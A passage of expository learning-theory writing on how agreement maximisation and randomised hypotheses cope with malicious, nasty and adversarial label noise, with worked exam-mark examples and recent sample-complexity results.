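In each model, the guarantee in the final column holds with probability at least 94%, because uniform convergence fails with probability at most 5% and the number of corrupt examples exceeds 250 with probability below 1%. More data would bring the guarantees closer to their limits but never below them. For example, about 53,000 examples reduce the inaccuracy of uniform convergence from 0.05 to 0.01, but the nasty noise bound stays above 0.20.

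### Kearns and Li's earlier theorem

Kearns and Li had already proved a guarantee of this kind for malicious noise and finite classes, with a shorter argument and cruder constants. In their version of the model, the learner draws positive and negative examples from separate sources and must reach an error below a chosen ε on each kind. The calculation is the same for both, so following it for one source is enough.

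The theorem assumes that η is below ε/4. It then states that, given enough examples, any rule that agrees with at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the received sample has an error below ε, with high probability. Write H for the finite class from which the learner chooses its hypothesis, and call a rule bad if its error is at least ε. The proof consists of two lines:

Pr[a bad rule agrees with a received example] ≤ (1 − η)(1 − ε) + η ≤ 1 − 3ε/4,

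Pr[some bad rule disagrees with at most εm/2 of m examples] ≤ |H| e^(−εm/24).

In the first line, an example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and a bad rule agrees with a genuine example with probability at most 1 − ε. The adversary supplies the example with probability η, and we assume the worst case, in which the bad rule always agrees with it. The bad rule therefore agrees with an example with probability at most 1 − ε(1 − η), which is at most 1 − 3ε/4 because η is below 1/4.

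A bad rule should therefore disagree with at least 3εm/4 examples on average. To pass the test, it needs enough luck to bring this count down to εm/2, which is two-thirds of the average. A Chernoff bound limits the chance of such luck: a count of independent events with average μ falls to (1 − β)μ or below with probability at most e^(−β²μ/2). Setting β = 1/3 and μ = 3εm/4 gives e^(−εm/24) for one rule, and a union bound multiplies this by the number of rules. The result is at most δ/2 once

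m ≥ (24/ε)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)).

The test is useful only if some rule passes it, so Kearns and Li also check the target. The target disagrees with fewer than εm/4 examples on average and fails only if it disagrees with more than εm/2. This happens with probability at most e^(−εm/12), which is also below δ/2 at the same sample size. With a single source of examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements passes whenever the target does.

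For 1,000 rules with ε and δ both equal to 0.05, the formula gives 5,087 examples of each kind. That is more than the 2,120 in the worked example, but the count grows in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 25,432 examples of each kind, while uniform convergence with accuracy 0.01 requires 52,984. Fewer examples suffice because the learner only has to distinguish a bad rule from one with a low disagreement rate, and low rates fluctuate less than rates near one half.

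Kearns and Li's theorem is simple, but it tolerates less noise than the direct count. For an error of ε = 0.05, the theorem requires a noise rate below 0.0125. The direct count's bound, η/(1 − η), gives the same error, apart from the sampling excess, at any noise rate up to ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.048. At a noise rate of 0.1, the theorem gives only error bounds above 0.4, while the direct count gives a bound close to 0.111.

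The learner can use any rule that passes the test, not just the best-fitting one, so an algorithm can succeed with an imperfect search. Kearns and Li call an algorithm that reliably finds such a rule a noise-tolerant Occam algorithm, because their theorem extends an earlier result for clean data called Occam's razor. That result shows that finding a rule that fits the data is enough for learning if the rule comes from a suitably small class.

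They also remark that their results carry over to an adversary that may modify any fixed fraction η of the sample, and they give the example of transmission equipment that malfunctions repeatedly for a short time. The argument is similar to the count for nasty noise. A bad rule makes about εm mistakes on the original sample. The adversary can hide at most ηm of them, which is less than εm/4, so about 3εm/4 remain visible and the bad rule still fails a test that allows only εm/2.

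### Why it matters who chooses the corrupt examples

Agreement maximisation can reach any desired error under random classification noise. Diochnos presents a theorem of Robert Sloan's showing that the same holds under malicious classification noise, where coin flips select labels and the adversary chooses whether to flip each selected label. With a large enough sample, agreement maximisation still reaches any error above zero, for any noise rate below 1/2. The adversary's freedom to decide how to change each label therefore does not by itself explain the limits of η/(1 − η) and 2η.

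The proof starts with the case where the adversary flips every selected label. This is ordinary random noise, and in a large sample the target disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does. If the adversary instead leaves some selected labels unflipped, each one reduces the target's disagreements by one and any other rule's by at most one, so the target's lead never shrinks.

A sufficient sample size is

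m ≥ (2/(ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)) ln(2|C|/δ),

where η_b is a known upper bound on the noise rate. For 1,000 rules, a noise rate of at most 0.1 and ε and δ equal to 0.05, the learner needs 13,246 examples. It then has an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, even though twice as many labels may be wrong as it is allowed to get wrong itself.

An adversary that picks its own targets is far more harmful, as Diochnos shows with rules that depend only on the number of ones in a bit string. In exam terms, suppose candidates take many modules, each passed with probability 1/2, and the overall result depends only on how many they pass. Agreement maximisation groups the candidates by that number and gives each group its majority label.

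If the adversary can flip slightly more than 10% of the labels, it chooses groups that together contain about 20% of all candidates and flips just over half of the labels in each. Agreement maximisation then adopts the wrong label for every chosen group, so its error is about 0.2. With many modules, each group is small, so the adversary can use nearly all of its budget. Under malicious classification noise at the same rate, only about 10% of the labels in each group would be open to tampering, so the correct label would keep its majority in every group that is well represented in the sample.

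The attack works because the adversary can concentrate its changes in chosen groups. Under adversarial label noise, it can do this without seeing the sample, by deciding in advance to flip each label in those groups with probability slightly above 1/2. A more careful proof therefore could not remove the factor of two from the 2η guarantee.

### What the argument does not require

Agreement maximisation doesn't use the noise rate η. The learner returns the rule with the fewest disagreements, and that rule satisfies the bound whatever the value of η. Under adversarial label noise and nasty noise, the sample size needed for uniform convergence doesn't depend on η either. In Sloan's theorem, by contrast, the sample must grow as η approaches 1/2 because the target's expected lead over a bad rule shrinks.

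If we don't know η, we can't tell how accurate the learned hypothesis is. Counting its disagreements with the examples isn't enough, because the false pass mark of 70 in the earlier example matched every corrupted verdict. To put a number on the guarantee, we need separate evidence that the noise rate is below some limit, such as an audit of a few hundred labels by a trusted examiner.

The proofs also depend only on the number of corrupt examples, not on their pattern. The errors can cluster near the pass mark, come in bursts or be chosen by an adversary that knows the target and the learning algorithm. One procedure therefore works for all the noise models. The proofs do require the genuine examples to be independent draws from D. The bounds against c* also require the target to belong to C, because the procedure considers only rules in C.

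The argument holds however the learner finds its rule and however long the search takes. The error bounds also rise only gradually if the search falls short. If the learner returns a rule whose disagreement rate is γ above the minimum, the same counting limits its error against the target to about 2η + γ under adversarial label noise and nasty noise, and to about (η + γ)/(1 − η) under malicious noise. At a noise rate of 0.1, missing the minimum by 0.02 raises the limit from 0.20 to 0.22 under nasty noise, and from 0.111 to 0.133 under malicious noise.

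Checking all 1,000 rules against 2,120 examples takes 2.12 million comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. If the class grows to a million rules, the required sample grows only to 3,501 examples, but the number of comparisons rises to about 3.5 billion.

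## Can any method be more accurate than agreement maximisation?

Agreement maximisation reduces the error against the target to about η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and about 2η under the other adversarial models. No learner that returns a fixed rule can guarantee a lower error, however many examples or however much computation it uses. A learner that returns a randomised hypothesis can do better, and under malicious noise it can halve the error.

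### Two targets, one stream of data

Kearns and Li proved the limit for malicious noise with what they called the *method of induced distributions*. It pairs each of several possible targets with its own adversary, so that the examples reaching the learner have the same distribution whichever target is true. More examples then don't help the learner tell these targets apart, so it has to guess.

In its simplest form, the argument needs two rules and two inputs. Suppose every candidate has a mark of either 20 or 60, and the true pass mark is either 50 or 70. Both rules fail a 20, but they disagree about a 60. Let ε be the probability of a 60. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it supplies a 60 with the wrong verdict. If the true pass mark is 50, the learner receives

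- a 60 with a pass, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- a 60 with a fail, with probability η;
- a 20 with a fail, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε).

If the true pass mark is 70, the first two probabilities change places. The two streams of data are therefore identical when

(1 − η)ε = η, which gives ε = η/(1 − η).

A fixed rule must either pass or fail a 60, so its error is ε for one of the two pass marks. At a noise rate of 0.1, ε is 1/9. Out of 1,000 examples, about 100 are fake, and about 100 of the 900 genuine ones are candidates with a 60. Whichever pass mark is correct, the learner sees about 100 passes and 100 fails at 60, and about 800 fails at 20.

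A learner that chose between the two rules at random would still return the wrong one with probability at least 1/2 for at least one of the pass marks, so it could not guarantee an error below 1/9 with 95% confidence.

Kearns and Li stated the result as a limit on the noise rate. A learner that must reach an error below ε can tolerate only noise rates below ε/(1 + ε), which is the same equation solved for η. If the noise rate is higher than necessary for the attack, the adversary sometimes supplies honest examples. Their version draws positive and negative examples from separate sources, so it uses four inputs instead of two. It covers every class containing two rules that, across some four inputs, give all four possible pairs of labels. Their rule of thumb was that 90% accuracy requires a noise rate below about 10%.

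The method also works with more than two rules, and Kearns and Li used it to measure what a learner loses by relying on positive examples alone. For conjunctions on n bits, let rule j require only that bit j is 1, and let string j have its single 0 at position j. Rule j then rejects string j and accepts the other n − 1 strings. When rule j is the target, let those n − 1 strings share a probability of ε equally among the positive examples, and let the string of all ones have the rest. The adversary supplies string j as a positive example whenever it can. If η = (1 − η)ε/(n − 1), all n strings appear equally often, and the learner cannot tell from the positive examples which one the adversary supplied. A hypothesis that rejects all n strings has an error of ε on positive examples. A hypothesis that accepts string j can be wrong about every negative example, because string j may be the only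 negative example that occurs.

The noise rate must therefore be below ε/(n − 1) for the learner to succeed with probability above 1 − 1/n. For 100 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about one bad example in a thousand. The same limit applies to random classification noise when the learner receives only positive examples, but a learner that receives both positive and negative examples can tolerate any rate of such noise below 1/2.

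### A heavy point of mass 2η

A nasty adversary can make a mark ambiguous even when its probability is twice the noise rate. Suppose a 60 has probability 2η. The adversary flips half of the verdicts at 60, which uses its whole budget of η, so the learner sees equal numbers of passes and fails there whichever pass mark is correct. Any fixed rule then has an error of 2η under one of the two pass marks. Bshouty and colleagues proved this bound when they introduced nasty noise.

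The attack changes only labels, and the adversary can decide before seeing any data to label a 60 as a pass half the time. The limit of 2η therefore also holds for nasty classification noise and for adversarial label noise when error is measured against the target. When error is measured against the corrupted labels, the same attack gives a limit of η, because every prediction at 60, fixed or random, disagrees with half of the labels there. Agreement maximisation reaches that limit, so no method has a better guarantee by this measure.

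### Tossing a coin at the ambiguous mark

These proofs assume that the learner must give every 60 the same verdict. A randomised hypothesis can instead pass half of the candidates with that mark. Its error is then ε/2 under either pass mark, which is η/(2(1 − η)) for malicious noise and η for the attack on a point of mass 2η. No hypothesis can guarantee a smaller error on these data, because one that passes a 60 with probability q has errors of (1 − q)ε and qε under the two pass marks. These add up to ε, so one of them is at least ε/2.

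Tossing a new coin for every prediction guarantees an error of ε/2. Tossing one coin to choose between two fixed rules gives the same average error, but the actual error is either 0 or ε, and the learner cannot tell which. Kearns and Li remarked that all their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but their limit of ε/(1 + ε) does not.

Blanc argues that a ban on randomised hypotheses is artificial. The adversary in the lower bound produces random labels, while the learner has to give deterministic answers. Probabilities are also often more useful than verdicts, as in weather forecasts. The argument is less convincing for exams, because two candidates with the same mark of 60 could receive different results. An examiner who objects to this could obtain one trusted verdict on a 60, which would settle the true pass mark in this example.

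It is harder to find a learner that gains the same advantage for every class, where the ambiguity may be spread over many inputs and rules. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, the conference version of work by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors, raised the limit on the malicious noise rate from ε/(1 + ε) to 2ε/(1 + 2ε) for randomised hypotheses, which is equivalent to halving the error. The paper also gave a strategy that approaches the new limit for one class, all subsets of d elements.

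Blanc reports that Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors, in their 1999 journal paper, could approach the optimum for general classes only with a sample larger than the set of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached 6/7 of the error for fixed rules, or about 0.095 instead of 0.111 at a noise rate of 0.1. Their learner had to solve a difficult combinatorial problem, and it does not appear to run efficiently even with an ERM oracle. They left open whether a sample of reasonable size was enough to reach the optimum.

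### How a learner can reach the optimum under malicious noise

In April 2026 Blanc answered that question with a learner whose error is at most η/(2(1 − η)) + ε for every class of VC dimension d. For a fixed confidence level, it uses on the order of d/ε² examples. If an error of 0.51 × η/(1 − η) + ε is acceptable, the number of examples falls to order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner does not know which examples are genuine. However, if a particular rule c were the target, every example that disagrees with c would have to be corrupt. The learner looks for one hypothesis that would be accurate enough whichever rule in C turned out to be the target. For a rule c and a randomised hypothesis h, let N(c) be the number of received examples with which c disagrees. Let M(c, h) be the expected number of mistakes that h makes on the remaining examples. The loss is

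L(c, h) = (M(c, h) − N(c)/2)/m.

This is Blanc's loss function divided by four and rewritten as a count. Suppose that L(c, h) is at most zero for every c in C, and that the adversary controls k of the m examples. The target c* disagrees with at most k examples, so N(c*) is at most k. It agrees with every genuine example, so h makes at most k/2 mistakes on the genuine examples on average. Its error rate on these m − k examples is therefore at most k/(2(m − k)), a bound that approaches η/(2(1 − η)) in a large sample.

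In the sample with 100 passes and 100 fails at 60, the pass mark of 50 disagrees with the 100 fails. Under the condition for this rule, h can therefore make at most 50 expected mistakes on the other 900 examples. The pass mark of 70 disagrees with the 100 passes instead, so the same limit applies to the 900 examples other than those passes. A hypothesis that fails every example at 20 and tosses a fair coin for each example at 60 meets both limits exactly.

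A large class imposes many such conditions, and Blanc uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that one hypothesis can meet them all. The proof uses a game in which one player chooses a hypothesis, an opponent chooses a rule, and the opponent wins an amount equal to the loss. The loss is linear in the hypothesis's prediction probabilities. By the theorem, when both players may randomise, the first player does no worse by choosing first than by choosing after the opponent has announced a strategy. So it is enough to find a good reply to each probability distribution over the rules that the opponent might announce.

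That reply can be worked out one input at a time. Let p be the probability that the opponent's rule labels the input x as 1, and let q be the probability that the hypothesis predicts 1. Each copy of x with label 1 contributes, on average,

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)/2

to M − N/2, and each copy with label 0 contributes

(1 − p)q − p/2.

Neither contribution is positive if

(3p − 1)/(2p) ≤ q ≤ p/(2(1 − p)).

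A suitable q always exists, because the lower limit is no greater than the upper one when (2p − 1)² ≥ 0, which is always true. When the rules are evenly split, q must be exactly 1/2. When two-thirds of them favour a pass, q must be at least 3/4, so a hypothesis that copies the vote shares fails the condition. Always following the majority also fails, because q may not exceed 0.61 when 55% favour a pass.

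Blanc's hypothesis falls between these two. With probability 16/19 it predicts the majority vote of seven rules drawn from the opponent's distribution, and otherwise it uses a single rule drawn from that distribution. Near an even split, q must move away from 1/2 exactly twice as fast as p does. A majority of five rules moves it 1.875 times as fast and a majority of seven 2.1875 times, so mixing the single rule with the majority of seven lowers the rate to 2. Majorities of seven rules from C form a class whose VC dimension is at most a constant multiple of d. Uniform convergence therefore still holds with a sample of order d/ε², so a low error on the genuine examples implies a low error on new inputs.

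Searching all such hypotheses by brute force would already give an accurate learner. Blanc replaces the search with an iterative algorithm that uses an ERM oracle:

1. Put all the weight on one rule in C.
2. Treat the current weights as the opponent's distribution, and build the hypothesis from them with the seven-rule recipe.
3. Ask the oracle for the rule with the largest loss against this hypothesis.
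4. If that loss is at most ε, output the hypothesis. Otherwise, in round t, move a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the total weight to that rule and return to step 2.

The third step maximises agreement on a reweighted sample. An example that the current hypothesis gets wrong with probability e has weight 1 + 2e, so an example it always gets wrong counts three times as much as one it always gets right. An ordinary ERM oracle can handle the weights if the algorithm first draws a new dataset in which heavier examples appear more often.

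For the pass marks of 50 and 70, the algorithm might start with all the weight on 50. The hypothesis then passes every mark of 60, and the oracle returns 70, which has a loss of 0.05. Two-thirds of the weight moves to 70, and the chance of passing a mark of 60 falls to 20%. The oracle then returns 50, which has a loss of 0.03. Half of the weight moves to 50, and the chance rises to 80%. The chance is 31% and then 69% after the next two rounds, and it gradually settles at 50%.

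Blanc proves that this procedure is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising convex functions, and that it takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, each with one oracle call. The learner is therefore efficient whenever agreement maximisation is, but for many classes the oracle calls take up most of the computation.

### Nasty noise and the value of knowing the distribution

The same learner improves on the 2η error of agreement maximisation under nasty noise. Like agreement maximisation, it may be wrong on all k original examples that the adversary replaces, but on the ones left unchanged it makes at most k/2 expected mistakes instead of k. Its expected total is therefore at most 3k/2, so its error approaches 3η/2.

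Blanc also proves that when η is below about 1/3, no distribution-free learner can improve on this by more than a term of order 1/d. Above that rate, guessing every label at random, which has an error of 1/2, is about as good as any other method.

The lower bound starts from a set of d inputs that C shatters, with every labelling equally likely to be the truth. Two of the inputs are heavy, each with a probability of about η, and the rest are light. At the first heavy input, the adversary adds false examples until the labels look like fair coin tosses. At the second, it removes nearly all of the examples and gives the few that remain the wrong label, so that the input looks like a light one. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the second input has 10% of the true probability but supplies only about 0.08% of the sample, the same share as each light input.

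The learner can do no better than guess at random on the first heavy input, which adds η/2 to its expected error. It cannot distinguish the hidden input from the hundreds that look the same. Distrusting all their labels would add more error than it removed, so the learner accepts them and gets the hidden input wrong, which adds the full η.

This result also settles a question from Blanc and colleagues, who had shown how to convert a distribution-free learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. With the optimal τ, this formula gives exactly 3η/2, so the lower bound rules out any general conversion with a smaller overhead.

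A learner that knows D can see that an input with 10% of the probability has almost vanished from the sample. It can toss a coin there too, which reduces its total error to about η. To extend this idea to every class, Blanc estimates how much the adversary must have changed if a given rule c were the target. For any region F of the input space, let

A(c, F) = (the fraction of received examples that disagree with c or lie in F) − Pr[x lies in F].

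In a clean sample labelled by c, no example disagrees with c and the fraction of examples in F is close to F's probability, so A is close to zero. Each corrupted example can raise A by at most 1/m, so apart from sampling error, A is a lower bound on the fraction of examples that the adversary corrupted. In the attack above, if F contains every input except the hidden one, then every received example either lies in F or has the wrong label at the hidden input, so A(c*, F) = 1 − (1 − η) = η.

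The learner outputs a hypothesis whose error against each rule c is at most a small excess plus the largest value of A(c, F) over a limited family of regions, some of them randomised. A second minimax argument shows that such a hypothesis exists. For the target, this largest value is at most about η, so the error is at most η + ε. The learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples. About d/ε⁴ clean unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, can replace a full description of D. Blanc leaves an efficient version based on an ERM oracle as an open problem.

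### Copying the corrupted labels

Under adversarial label noise, a hypothesis that reproduced the corrupted labelling f exactly would have an error of at most η against the target. For example, if the adversary relabels marks from 70 up to 90 as fails, a hypothesis that copies the adversary's labels misclassifies 20% of candidates. Agreement maximisation may return a pass mark of 90, which has twice that error.

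In general, f may be too irregular to learn from a finite sample. Blanc requires only that, for every rule c in C, the hypothesis disagree with c at most about as often as the received labels do. The target disagrees with at most about an η fraction of the labels, so the hypothesis disagrees with the target on at most about an η + ε fraction of the inputs. This requirement is equivalent to *multiaccuracy*, a condition from algorithmic fairness research that keeps a predictor's average output correct across many groups at once.

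The minimax step is simpler here. If the opponent's rule labels x as 1 with probability p, predicting the more likely label disagrees with that rule with probability min(p, 1 − p), and no received label can disagree with the rule less often. Blanc approximates this majority prediction with a vote among on the order of 1/ε² sampled rules. The resulting learner also works under nasty classification noise and makes on the order of 1/ε² oracle calls. It needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is more than the malicious noise learner needs.

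### Why the learner must go outside the class

All these learners use majority votes among rules in C. Blanc shows that the simpler method of choosing one rule from C at random for each prediction cannot reach the optimal errors, even for a class with d = 1.

In one example, there are ten equally likely inputs and a class of ten rules, each of which labels a different input as 1 and the rest as 0. At a noise rate of 0.1, the adversary can relabel the target's single 1 as 0, so the learner sees only zeros and cannot tell which rule is the target. Predicting 0 everywhere has an error of 0.1, but that rule is not in the class. A mixture, which chooses among the ten rules at random, must give at least one of them a probability of 0.1 or less. If that rule is the target, the mixture chooses a wrong rule at least 90% of the time. Every wrong rule errs on two of the ten inputs, so the mixture's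 error is at least 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A similar construction for malicious noise forces an error of 0.1 on every mixture, while the optimum is 0.056.

No single learner is optimal for both malicious noise and adversarial label noise. Suppose that 70% of the received examples are fails at a mark of 20, 20% are passes at 60 and 10% are fails at 60. Malicious noise at a rate of 0.1 could produce these data if every fail at 60 were fake. In that case, a mark of 60 has a probability of 2/9 among the genuine examples, and the correct verdict on it is a pass. The hypothesis must then pass a 60 at least three-quarters of the time to keep its error within the optimum of 1/18.

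The same data could also come from adversarial label noise at a rate of 0.2, with every pass at 60 a corrupted fail. A 60 then occurs with probability 0.3, so the hypothesis must pass it at most two-thirds of the time to keep its error within 0.2. No pass probability meets both conditions. The two cases have different noise rates, so the proof concerns learners that are not given η, such as Blanc's malicious noise learner. That learner still guarantees 3η/2 under adversarial label noise, so a single method can improve on the best guarantee for fixed rules in every model, though it is not optimal in all of them.

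### What "optimal" means for agreement maximisation

The table gives the best error a learner can guarantee at a noise rate of 0.1, excluding the excess ε. The figure of 0.150 also excludes the term of order 1/d.

| Noise model and measure of error | Fixed rule | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Nasty noise, unknown distribution | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 0.200 | 0.100 |
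| Adversarial label noise, against the target | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial label noise, against the corrupted labels | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Agreement maximisation achieves every figure in the fixed-rule column, and no other learner restricted to fixed rules has a better worst-case guarantee. When randomised hypotheses are allowed, it remains optimal only in the last row.

We can also infer little about any particular distribution from a worst-case guarantee. The lower bounds for fixed rules rely on a heavy point, a single input with a substantial share of the probability. If there are no heavy points, Blanc shows how to convert a randomised hypothesis into a fixed rule of nearly the same accuracy. The conversion makes the random choice for each input once, in advance, and keeps the result. A short random seed can generate all these choices, so the rule stays quick to evaluate. The rule labels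 some inputs wrongly, but over many light inputs its error averages out to nearly that of the randomised hypothesis.

If no input has a probability above p_max, the conversion adds error of order √(p_max ln(1/δ)). When p_max is one in a million and the required confidence is 99%, the square root is about 0.002. When exam marks are on a continuous scale, a learner can therefore return a fixed rule with an error close to η under adversarial label noise, while agreement maximisation may still return one with an error of 2η.

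## Does noise change which classes can be learned, or only how many examples they need?

The guarantees so far, for both fixed rules and randomised hypotheses, hold for every class of finite VC dimension. Classes of infinite VC dimension can't be learned even from clean data. Noise therefore doesn't change which classes are learnable, as long as an error of order η is acceptable and computing power is unlimited. It does raise the number of examples needed, but mainly when the error must be very close to the best achievable.

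### The equivalence theorem with noise

Call a class C *learnable to order η* if, for some constant a, a learner can reach an error of at most aη + ε against the target with probability at least 1 − δ, at every noise rate η and for every ε and δ above zero. The sample size may depend on η, ε and δ, but not on the target or the distribution. Under the same mild measurability condition as the noise-free theorem, three statements are equivalent:

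1. C has finite VC dimension.
2. C is PAC learnable from clean examples.
3. C is learnable to order η under adversarial label noise.

The first statement implies the third because agreement maximisation achieves error 2η + ε. The third implies the second because aη + ε becomes ε when η = 0. If the learner requires a positive noise rate, we can run it with η = ε/(2a) and an excess error of ε/2. Its guarantee also covers clean data, since the adversary need not change any labels, so its error is at most aη + ε/2 = ε. The second statement implies the first by the noise-free theorem.

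As Blanc and colleagues noted, the theorem also holds with malicious or nasty noise in the third statement, because agreement maximisation still has error at most 2η + ε. It also holds if improper or randomised hypotheses are allowed, because the noise-free lower bound already covers them.

### What a small excess costs

The best possible sample sizes are also known up to constant factors. As Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, states them, learning to error ε from clean data takes order

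(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. With arbitrary labels, coming within ε of the best rule in C takes order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 1,000 and d/ε² is 100,000. Actual guarantees have large constants. For halfspaces in nine dimensions, which have d = 10, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives a sample size of 82,755 clean examples at 99% confidence. With noisy labels, the second-sample bound on uniform convergence gives about 57 million.

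The square arises because a slightly biased coin is hard to tell from a fair one. Without noise, a single example establishes the label of its input, so the learner can reject a bad rule after seeing one example that the rule gets wrong. If the rule errs on a region of probability ε, such an example appears about once in 1/ε draws. Now suppose that every candidate has a mark of 60 and that the noisy labels are passes with probability either 0.505 or 0.495. The better verdict disagrees with 49.5% of the labels and the worse one with 50.5%, so choosing the worse one gives an excess error of 0.01.

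In m examples, the expected number of passes differs from m/2 by 0.005m, while the standard deviation is about √m/2. With 1,000 examples, the expected difference is 5 and the standard deviation is about 16, so random variation obscures the difference. The two are equal at 10,000 examples, which is 1/ε², and the learner needs about 54,000 to pick the better verdict 99% of the time. In a class of VC dimension d, the adversary can set up a separate coin at each of d shattered inputs, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples at each input.

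These coins are almost fair, so the noise rate is close to 1/2. At lower noise rates, the adversary can afford ambiguous labels only on inputs with a total probability p, and the best rule then disagrees with about p/2 of all labels. To keep the excess at ε, each coin needs a bias of order ε/p, so each of the d inputs must appear about p²/ε² times. Only a fraction p of the sample lands on these inputs, which gives a total of about dp/ε². Writing opt for the error of the best rule in C against the received labels, we get a sample size of order

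d × opt/ε² + d/ε.

The second term is the number of examples needed to learn from clean data. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 11,000 when opt = 0.1 and 2,000 when opt = 0.01.

If ε is about as large as opt, both terms are of order d/ε. Reaching twice the best rule's disagreement rate therefore takes about as many examples as reaching an error of opt with clean labels. Noise adds little to the number of examples needed for an error of order η. The 1/ε² dependence appears only when the target excess error is much smaller than η.

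### Labels that never change

The coin argument works only if the adversary can label the same mark differently on different occasions. If the adversary must fix one label for each input, a learner that sees one 60 in the sample knows the label of every other 60, so it can memorise the labels it has seen.

How much this helps depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. When K is infinite, as for pass marks on a continuous scale, the sample size must still grow like 1/ε², because the adversary can spread the uncertainty over so many marks that the learner rarely sees the same one twice. When K is finite, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that order K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed confidence level, up to logarithmic factors,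 and that some classes need this many. The whole-number pass marks from 0 to 100 have K = 100 and d = 1. At ε = 0.01, the new expression is about 460, compared with 10,000 for d/ε².

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Let K inputs share a probability p, and let the adversary give a fraction 1/2 + γ of them the same label. A rule that gives all of them this majority label beats random guessing by γp. A learner can match it in two ways:

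- It can find out which label is in the majority, which takes about 1/γ² of these inputs.
- It can memorise the labels it sees and guess the rest, which is just as good once it has seen about 2γK of the inputs.

The adversary does the most damage when both routes take about equally long, which happens when γ is about K^(−1/3). The learner then needs about K^(2/3) of the inputs, which arrive at a rate of p per example. Since the excess at stake is ε = γp, the sample size is about K^(2/3)/p = K^(1/3)/ε.

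### Where agreement maximisation wastes examples

For a constant value of opt, agreement maximisation needs only order d/ε² examples, which is the best possible. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) found that when opt is small, its excess error, like that of every other proper learner, can be larger than necessary by a factor of order √ln(1/opt). Since the excess shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, removing this factor can take order ln(1/opt) times as many examples. At opt = 0.01, ignoring constants, the excess can be about 2.1 times as large for the same sample size, or the sample may need to be about 4.6 times as large for the same excess.

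Their proof uses a class in which every rule is slightly wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and every label is 1, but each rule in the class must label exactly ten inputs as 0. Ten of the inputs are slightly rarer than the others, so the best rule labels those ten as 0. A proper learner can only look for the inputs that appear least often in its sample. Some of the 990 ordinary inputs will be unusually scarce by chance, and the learner mistakes them for the rare ones. The more ordinary inputs there are, the more extreme these chance shortages become, which produces the logarithm. An improper learner can predict 1 everywhere and make no mistakes.

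For general classes, Hanneke and colleagues built an improper learner called DisagreeingExperts. It first looks for two rules that are both nearly optimal but disagree on a substantial set of inputs. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

err(h₁, f) + err(h₂, f) = Pr[h₁ and h₂ disagree] + 2 Pr[both are wrong].

If two rules each have an error of 10% and disagree on 6% of inputs, both are wrong on only 7%. On the 94% of inputs where they agree, their error rate is therefore about 7.4%, which makes this region easier to learn. The learner sets aside the inputs where they disagree and searches for another such pair on the rest. If it finds none, all the nearly optimal rules are so similar that sampling error affects them almost equally, and agreement maximisation can compare them more accurately than usual.

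After enough rounds, the learner trains one rule on the inputs where every pair agreed and another on the inputs where some pair disagreed. The second region has few examples, so its rule is less accurate, but the loss there adds little to the total because the region's probability is only of order opt. The final hypothesis applies the rule for whichever region an input falls in.

This learner is optimal except when opt is very small, where a factor of ln⁵(m/d) remains in a lower-order term. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that factor with a different improper learner, whose excess error is of order

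√(opt × (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

For every value of opt, this matches a lower bound going back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. The learner is built from a procedure that predicts each label in a sample from all the other examples and makes only slightly more mistakes in total than the best rule in C. It trains such procedures on successively longer parts of the sample, averages their predictions, and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

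The result establishes how the error scales, but not which method to use on real data. The constant in the proof is 2 × 10⁸, so for d = 10, opt = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the error bound stays above 1 until the sample reaches roughly 10¹⁷ examples. Agreement maximisation is worse by at most a logarithmic factor and has far better proven constants.

### Just below the limit for malicious noise

Under malicious noise, a learner that returns a fixed rule can guarantee an error of ε only if the noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε). Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors asked how many examples it needs when the rate is a distance Δ below this limit. An early version of their work, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, proves that every class of VC dimension d, apart from trivial ones, requires order

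ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples.

The first term comes from another coin problem. In the earlier attack on a mark of 60, which has probability ε, genuine and false verdicts on a 60 are equally frequent when the noise rate is at the limit. When the rate is Δ below the limit, genuine verdicts outnumber false ones by an average of (1 + ε)Δ per example. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, a sample of 100,000 contains about 18,000 candidates with a 60, and the correct verdict leads by 110 on average. The standard deviation of this lead is about 134, so the wrong verdict is still often more frequent in the sample. With m examples, the average lead grows like Δm and its standard deviation like √(εm), so the learner needs m of order ε/Δ².

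Close to the limit, agreement maximisation needs at least order dε/Δ² examples. With d = 10 and the same ε and Δ, that is a million, while the lower bound for all learners is 110,000. For the class of all subsets of d elements, Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors found a different algorithm that needs fewer examples, matching the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

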